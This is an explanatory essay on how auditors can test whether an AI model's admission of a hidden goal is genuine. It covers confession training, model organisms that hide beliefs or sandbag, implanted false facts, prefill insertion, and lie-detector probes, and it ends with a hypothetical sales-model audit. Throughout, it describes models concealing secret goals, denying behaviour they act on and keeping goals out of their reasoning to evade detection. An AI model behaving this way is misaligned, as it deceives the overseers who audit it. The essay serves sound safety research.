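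In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average. The 4.4% appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in half of all cases, it would have failed to admit about 9% of its misbehavior.

The 4.4% does not cover false admissions, in which the model follows an instruction and then reports that it did not. A model that confessed to everything would score 0% on this measure because it would conceal nothing. OpenAI says errors in the reports were usually benign and came from confusion rather than an attempt to mislead. The training should discourage false admissions, because a separate model scores each report for accuracy. But this scoring model often has no independent record of whether the answer followed the instructions, so it could sometimes reward a convincing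 false admission. OpenAI replies that a true account is generally easier to support with evidence than an invented one.

Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) report a false-admission rate in *Spilling the Beans*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question and then said whether its answer was true. Every question appeared twice, once with a correct answer that the model stood by and once with a wrong answer that it admitted was wrong. This balance matters because a model trained only on admissions might learn to say its answers were wrong even when they were right.

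The researchers then gave the model longer tasks, such as booking flights or tutoring a student. In half of the runs, they also gave it a secret goal, such as getting the student to open a suspicious link, and told it to keep this confidential. Afterwards they asked it to choose between a statement that it had hidden goals and a statement that it did not. Before the training, the model never admitted to a secret goal. After the training, it admitted to nearly all of them, and it falsely admitted to having one in only 0% to 1% of the runs where it had none.

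With a false-admission rate of 1%, the reported results imply that the model admitted to about 97% of real secret goals. The auditor who started with a 5% probability that the model had a secret goal would raise it to about 84% after an admission. On these figures, training a model to confess makes its admissions much more informative because it increases true admissions without adding many false ones.

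The result may not extend to goals that a model picks up during training, which worry auditors most and would be harder for the model to report accurately. In this test, the secret goal was written in the model's instructions, so an honest answer only required it to report text it had been given. The innocent runs had no such text, so a false admission would have required the model to invent a goal. The model also admitted to what it had been told to do even when it had failed to do it, so its admissions were better evidence of what it had been told to do than of what it had done.

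Li and colleagues' question was also neutral, with the innocent answer printed beside the guilty one. An interrogator convinced of a model's guilt would not ask it that way. A harder test would let a model trained to confess finish its work correctly, then have someone in authority blame it for a failure it did not cause, as Mao and colleagues did with their agents.

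## Testing whether an AI's admission reflects a changed self-model

A model that accepts blame under questioning may do so for only one reply, then drop the admission when someone asks again more neutrally. It may keep accepting blame for the rest of the conversation, because it rereads the conversation each time it replies, including the accusation and its own admission. Or the admission may come from the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, in which case it can appear in a conversation where nobody has accused the model of anything.

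Conversation alone does not change a model's weights. Unless developers later train the model on its conversations, or software saves notes for it to read next time, every conversation starts from the same point. A fresh conversation is a poor equivalent of Tom's call from the car park, because Tom still remembered the interrogation when he rang his brother. A model in a fresh conversation has no record of being questioned, so if it denies the goal there, it has not retracted anything. The denial also does not show that the model was only complying earlier. Anna would also deny the theft if someone erased the officer's claim about the camera from her memory.

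An admission that comes from the weights may still not reflect a belief. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model that developers have trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may now believe this, or it may still represent the sky as blue and be lying. It may also have learned only to produce certain words in response to certain questions, as a conditioned reflex, without representing them as true or false. This last possibility has no clear human counterpart, because even a suspect who recites his confession by rote has some opinion about whether he did it.

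A model trained on many transcripts of confessions might write "I have a hidden goal" in every new conversation where someone asked about its goals. But that admission would be part of a self-model only if the model also acted on it. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

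### Taking the pressure away

The easiest test is to remove the pressure and ask again. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, did this using only factual questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. A user then pressed a false answer on the model in up to four messages, beginning with a contradiction and ending with an appeal to authority. The researchers saved the conversation when the model first adopted the false answer, then continued it from there in several separate ways.

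The table shows how Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, answered the same final question in 46 of these cases.

| What the model could see when asked again | Correct answers out of 46 |
|---|---|
| The full conversation, with the pressure and its own false answer | 16 |
| Only the original question and its first, correct answer | 32 |
| Only the original question and a neutral acknowledgment | 42 |
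| No earlier conversation | 41 |

Llama evidently still had the correct answer, because it usually gave it once the pressure was gone. The false answer mostly lasted only as long as the conversation.

Another small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, adopted false answers in 92.5% of cases, about as often as Llama did in the main study (95.8%). But when the researchers asked again with the whole conversation still in its context, DeepSeek was right in all 62 cases, while Llama was right in only 24 of 300. The comparison is loose because each model was tested on the questions it could answer beforehand. Still, an auditor who counted only how often each model gave in would have rated the two about equally unreliable and missed that DeepSeek recovered as soon as it was asked again.

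A model that fails to recover may hedge or decline to answer instead of repeating the false answer. In an earlier run with five models, Dutta and colleagues collected 126 answers to a further question with the full conversation in view. Of these, 68 were correct, 36 hedged or declined to answer, and 20 repeated the false answer. An auditor should therefore count "I'm not sure" separately from a repeated admission.

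Resets did not help models in general. Only Llama 3.2 3B still showed a clear benefit after the researchers accounted for the number of comparisons. They also tested six larger models through online services and collected 87 cases of a model adopting a false answer. With the conversation retained, these models were right in 79 of the 87 cases, which left few errors for a reset to correct. Without it, they were right in 75.

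An auditor may prefer to withdraw an accusation rather than delete it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether a withdrawal undoes the pressure, using seven models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, or 14 combinations. A user argued repeatedly for a wrong answer, then either told the model to ignore the earlier messages or admitted having been wrong. Shnaidman compared the probabilities the model then gave each option with those it gave when nobody had pressed it. The probabilities returned to normal in only two or three of the 14 combinations.

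Deleting the pressure worked in all 14, but that was almost guaranteed because little remained except the original question. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11. Adding trusted evidence while leaving the pressure in place raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, but that evidence came from the benchmark's own answers, so the models may simply have deferred to a better source.

Deleting the earlier conversation can also remove real evidence. Dutta and colleagues tried a policy in which a model that had changed its answer had to answer again in fresh conversations. The policy eliminated the few false answers that had persisted, but the number of genuine corrections the model accepted fell from 163 out of 200 to zero, because the fresh conversations didn't include the corrections. Similarly, an agent that admits to deleting a file after reading a log that shows it did so would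 probably deny it, wrongly, in a fresh conversation without the log. An auditor should therefore remove the accusation but keep any real evidence.

These questions were about the outside world, and the models had shown they could answer them. But a model asked whether it has a hidden goal may have no stored answer to return to. In that case, removing the pressure can show that the conversation produced the admission, but it may not reveal what the model would have truthfully said about itself without the pressure.

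### Looking for the belief where nobody asks about it

Kelman expected an internalized view to affect people's behavior even when nobody was observing them. Cooney and colleagues applied a similar idea to *model organisms*, which are models that researchers give a known flaw in order to study it. They made 13 from two Qwen models. For each, they wrote instructions describing a hidden behavior, collected about 2,000 questions, recorded how the model answered while following the instructions, and had another model edit the answers. They then removed the instructions and trained the model on the edited answers, so the behavior no longer depended on any text in the conversation.

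One of these models acts as though the user is a woman, but says it has no information when asked whether the user is male or female. If the user asks it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it writes *je suis allée*, the form for a female speaker. The translation request doesn't ask about gender, so it doesn't trigger the denial the model has learned.

The researchers then tried questions unlike those in the training. Models trained to hold a belief about the user's gender acted on it 60% of the time if they were based on Qwen 3.5 and 78% if based on Qwen 3.6. Even a firmly held belief would not produce 100%, because many of the questions can be answered well without revealing anyone's gender. An earlier model that another team had trained to treat users as female still assumed they were male 23% of the time.

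Models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. This figure is harder to interpret than the translation results because the training included this kind of written reasoning. A model could write about underperforming out of habit, but to choose *allée* in a sentence about a bakery, it has to apply what it has learned about the user.

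An auditor can also use this method to test whether something a model admits affects its behavior at all, whereas Cooney and colleagues' model denies something that does affect its behavior. If a model says that it secretly favors one supplier, she can ask it, without mentioning favoritism, to draft a budget, compare three quotations and write a program that places orders. She should also give the same tasks to the model as it was before the suspect training and compare the results.

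A broad effect makes a simple reflex less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a trained reflex can also spread to new situations. Cooney and colleagues also note that researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if it appears somewhere they can see it, so the models they study are those whose beliefs can be detected. A belief that never appeared in the reasoning or in unrelated tasks would not have passed their checks.

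### How firmly a trained belief holds

Training can also implant a false belief, and some of these beliefs are hard to argue away. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. One method stated the fact in the model's instructions, using the most convincing of 20 versions. Another, *synthetic document finetuning*, trained the model on thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the fact were true.

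The researchers judged how deeply the model held each belief in three ways: whether it used the fact in loosely related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal states resembled those for facts it had learned normally. Beliefs that came from instructions and those that came from documents both did well on related tasks. For example, a model that had learned the false baking temperature would use it when writing code for a smart oven. When challenged, the model often gave up beliefs that came from instructions but mostly kept those that came from documents. The researchers challenged it either by telling it that its training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense, or by having a second model argue with it for four turns.

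The main exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when researchers asked the model to find errors in a passage stating it. Whether a model seems to hold a belief can therefore depend on the test, and an auditor who only had this model solve problems would have thought it was convinced.

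The internal evidence was also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false facts as true, however the researchers had implanted them. This included facts given through instructions, which the model abandoned when challenged, so a "true" classification is weak evidence of a firm belief. Probes trained specifically to find implanted facts caught most of them but missed the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. Slocum and colleagues add that a detectable difference does not prove the model disbelieves a fact, because the invented documents had quirks of style that a probe could pick up.

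These were isolated facts rather than goals, so the results may not carry over unchanged. But they suggest how a lasting counterpart to an internalized false confession could arise. If a model's training data included many documents describing it as having a secret aim, it might come to hold that claim as firmly as it holds a claim about baking temperature. It would have little knowledge that contradicts the claim, just as it has little that contradicts an invented recent event.

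Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to treat any statement inside a special tag in its instructions as something it already knew. The model acted on new false facts, without mentioning where they came from, in 9% of simple cases before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The resulting beliefs fall between those that last for a conversation and those in the weights, because the readiness to believe was in the weights but each belief was present only while the tag contained it. These beliefs gave way under challenge more often than those implanted by training on each fact separately.

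In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on a fact without mentioning the tag. The scores rose, but the researchers warn that the model may only have learned to stop revealing its source. They also do not claim that it believed statements about its own situation, because it is impossible to tell from behavior whether a model believes such a statement or is going along with it. The same problem arises when a model admits to a hidden goal, since the goal is part of its own situation.

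### Whether the report and the behavior share a cause

One way around this problem is to look inside the model and check whether its admission depends on whatever produces the behavior. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) argue that a model's report about itself must meet two requirements to be trusted. It must be *faithful*, meaning it matches what the model does, and *grounded*, meaning the process it describes causes the report. A report could be faithful without being grounded if it was correct by luck or if the model had learned a correct description from somewhere else.

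Their experiment gave models preferences that common sense could not supply. They invented 100 characters, each with randomly chosen tastes in one kind of product. Gregor Samsa, for example, had to choose between washing machines that differed in noise, price and three other features. The value of a machine to him was

U = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + p₅ × s₅

where each s is the machine's position between the lowest and highest possible value of a feature, and each p is how much Gregor cares about that feature, from −100 to 100. The researchers trained the models only on which of two machines he would pick. In separate conversations, they asked for the five weights. They also worked out the weights from the models' choices, and measured faithfulness as the correlation between those and the reported ones.

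Training can change a model's behavior well before the model can describe the change accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the preference weights inferred from the choices of a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but the model's reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. An auditor who questioned the model at 1,000 steps would have received poor descriptions of the preferences it was acting on. Smaller Qwen models trained the same way never became good at reporting.

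To see whether the accurate reports were grounded, the researchers trained small sets of extra weights on top of both versions, one new character at a time. They kept 32 matched pairs in which both models chose well but only the one based on the later version reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the extra weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others.

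These estimates can be wrong, so the researchers checked them by intervening on the models. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task, choosing or reporting, and tested the model on the other. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the effect, which is good evidence that choosing and reporting drew on the same weights.

The method separates groups of models better than it classifies individual ones. The similarity scores had a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If both sets of scores follow a normal curve, a high score is much more informative than a low one. A score of 0.34 is about 11 times as likely in a faithful model as in an unfaithful one, while a score of 0.08 is about four times as likely in an unfaithful model. All the faithful models shared one starting point and all the unfaithful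 ones shared another, so longer training may explain part of the gap between the groups' scores.

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which reports accurately without access to its own process. Anna would be one if she really had taken the money, because her true confession would have come from the officer rather than her memory.

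### Words put in a model's mouth

If a model has some record of what it meant to do, it should be able to disown words it never chose to say. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, using models from Anthropic, where he works. A model read a sentence and was asked for the first word that came to mind. The experimenter replaced its answer with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. The models usually replied that it had been an accident.

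Lindsey then repeated the test, this time adding a pattern of activity that represents bread to the model's internal states while it read the sentence, before the forced word appeared. The model now often claimed the word as its own and made up a reason why it had thought of bread. To control for the effect of tampering in general, Lindsey also added the pattern for an unrelated word. Adding the bread pattern after the forced word, during the question about it, had no similar effect.

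The timing suggests that the model was using an earlier internal state to decide whether the word was its own. This is some evidence that the model keeps the kind of record that grounded reports need. It also means that a false record can lead the model to make a claim that seems sincere about having done something, and to invent an explanation for it. Of all the AI experiments, this one comes closest to an internalized false confession. A less dramatic explanation is that the planted idea made the sentence seem to be about bread, so the word looked like a sensible response. However, the model could generally still copy out the sentence when an idea was planted this way.

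Nobody can plant ideas this way by talking to a model, so the experiment does not show that questioning could have the same effect. Lindsey also describes the ability as highly unreliable. In another experiment, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, noticed and named a planted idea only about 20% of the time. He does not count a correct report as introspection if the model inferred it from its own earlier replies. An agent that concludes from a record of its actions that it must have had a hidden goal is only making an inference, as Anna did.

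Models also respond differently to their own text without being asked about it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), chat models predicted the next word more confidently when reading their own earlier text than when reading another model's. Models without chat training showed almost no such difference. But when the researchers asked whether someone had inserted text into a reply, the models' answers depended on a different internal mechanism. A model may therefore react to text as foreign and still give the wrong answer about who wrote it.

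In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in behavior. They inserted text that went against a model's usual preferences, such as praise for blockbuster games in the replies of a model that preferred independent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on how the researchers made them, and never disowned its own text. Identifying an insertion and resisting it were only loosely related. When the inserted words began the answer itself, the model flagged them but still went along with them in 28% of cases. When they formed a whole earlier reply, it returned to its own preference without flagging anything in 28% of cases.

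Some models judged authorship partly by whether the work was good. In coding tasks, Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim successes as their own than failures, while Claude Opus 4.6 disowned almost everything, including most of its own successes. Hidden formatting marks also revealed some insertions. When asked only to continue an altered conversation, models almost never objected, so an auditor has to ask them directly.

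An investigator can write an admission that the model never made, insert it as an earlier reply, and ask the model whether it is true. If the model confirms the invented admission as readily as the real one, its confirmation of the real one is very weak evidence.

### Why lie detectors do not settle it

A reliable lie detector would make much of this work unnecessary. Cooney and colleagues compared four kinds, and the table gives their *balanced accuracy*, the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest answers. Guessing scores 0.50. The middle column covers models instructed to lie about facts, and the last column the model organisms.

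| Detector | Lying on instructions | Lying after training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe applied after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Another model reading the reasoning | – | 0.82 |

The detectors did poorly for different reasons. When the researchers told an ordinary model to hide the user's gender instead of training it to, the first probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than guessing, so they seem to detect this kind of lie poorly whether the model is trained or told to tell it. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the same instructed lies, so training probably weakened it. The cutoff for calling an answer a lie also mattered. The first probe often scored lies higher than honest answers, but few lies passed the cutoff, which the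 researchers had set to flag only 1% of ordinary replies.

Judging by the model's written reasoning worked much better, but the comparison favored this method because Cooney and colleagues kept only examples in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. A model that kept its goal out of its reasoning would be much harder to catch.

These experiments also tested false denials, whereas an auditor examining an admission needs to know whether the model is confessing to something it represents as untrue. The researchers discarded cases in which an honest model falsely said it had lied, because those cases would have interfered with training the "did you lie?" probe. That probe, which held up best of the probes tested, was therefore never trained on the kind of answer the auditor is worried about.

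### One admission, tested in order

Suppose a software company uses a model to recommend its plans to customers. An auditor suspects that the latest round of training taught the model to push the premium plan, which is the most expensive. She accuses it in four increasingly firm messages, and it replies: "I have been steering customers toward the premium plan, which my developers did not intend." She also has the version of the model from before that training. All the results below are invented.

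She first saves the conversation at the point of the admission, then asks the model a neutral question about its goals 40 times in each of several conditions. The model repeats the admission 36 times with the full conversation in view, 22 times when neutral text replaces her accusations, and 21 times in a fresh conversation. The previous version makes the same admission in 4 of 40 fresh conversations. Her pressure explains some of the admissions, but the latest training has also raised the rate in fresh conversations from 10% to about half. If the new version had made the admission in only 5 fresh conversations, she would have concluded that her questioning had produced most of the admissions.

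The training could still have taught the model to confess by reflex, perhaps because the data included confessions by other sales assistants. So she gives both versions 200 requests from customers who need only the basic plan. The new version recommends the premium plan to 62 of them and the previous version to 24. The new version also makes the premium plan the default more often when she asks for order form code. The admission now matches the model's behavior in tasks where nobody mentioned goals.

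A faulty price list could produce the same recommendations without any goal, so she reads the model's reasoning. It mentions increasing the value of the sale in 15 of the 62 cases and never mentions an incorrect price. This supports the admission, although written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer.

Next she measures how far recommending the premium plan and admitting to it depend on the same weights, and gets a similarity of 0.30. In Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, that would be typical of a faithful model. But their figures come from one specially trained model making choices about products such as washing machines, and she has no group of sales models with known goals for comparison, so she records the result but treats it as weak evidence.

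Finally, she writes a false admission in the model's own style, saying that it discourages customers from claiming refunds. The company's records show that it does not. She inserts this admission as an earlier reply in 40 fresh conversations, inserts the one about the premium plan in another 40, and asks the model each time whether the admission is true. The model confirms the refund admission 12 times and the premium admission 33 times. It is too ready to accept statements inserted as its own, but it does distinguish between a claim that fits its behavior and one that does not.

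The best explanation of these results is that training changed both what the model recommends and what it represents about itself. She has less reason to think the model pursues higher sales as a goal, meaning that it looks for new ways to increase them, because all her tasks involved choosing a plan. She could test this by giving it a task in which the only way to raise sales is one it never saw in training. The company doesn't need to wait for the answer to correct the model, because 62 customers received bad advice whether or not it had a goal.
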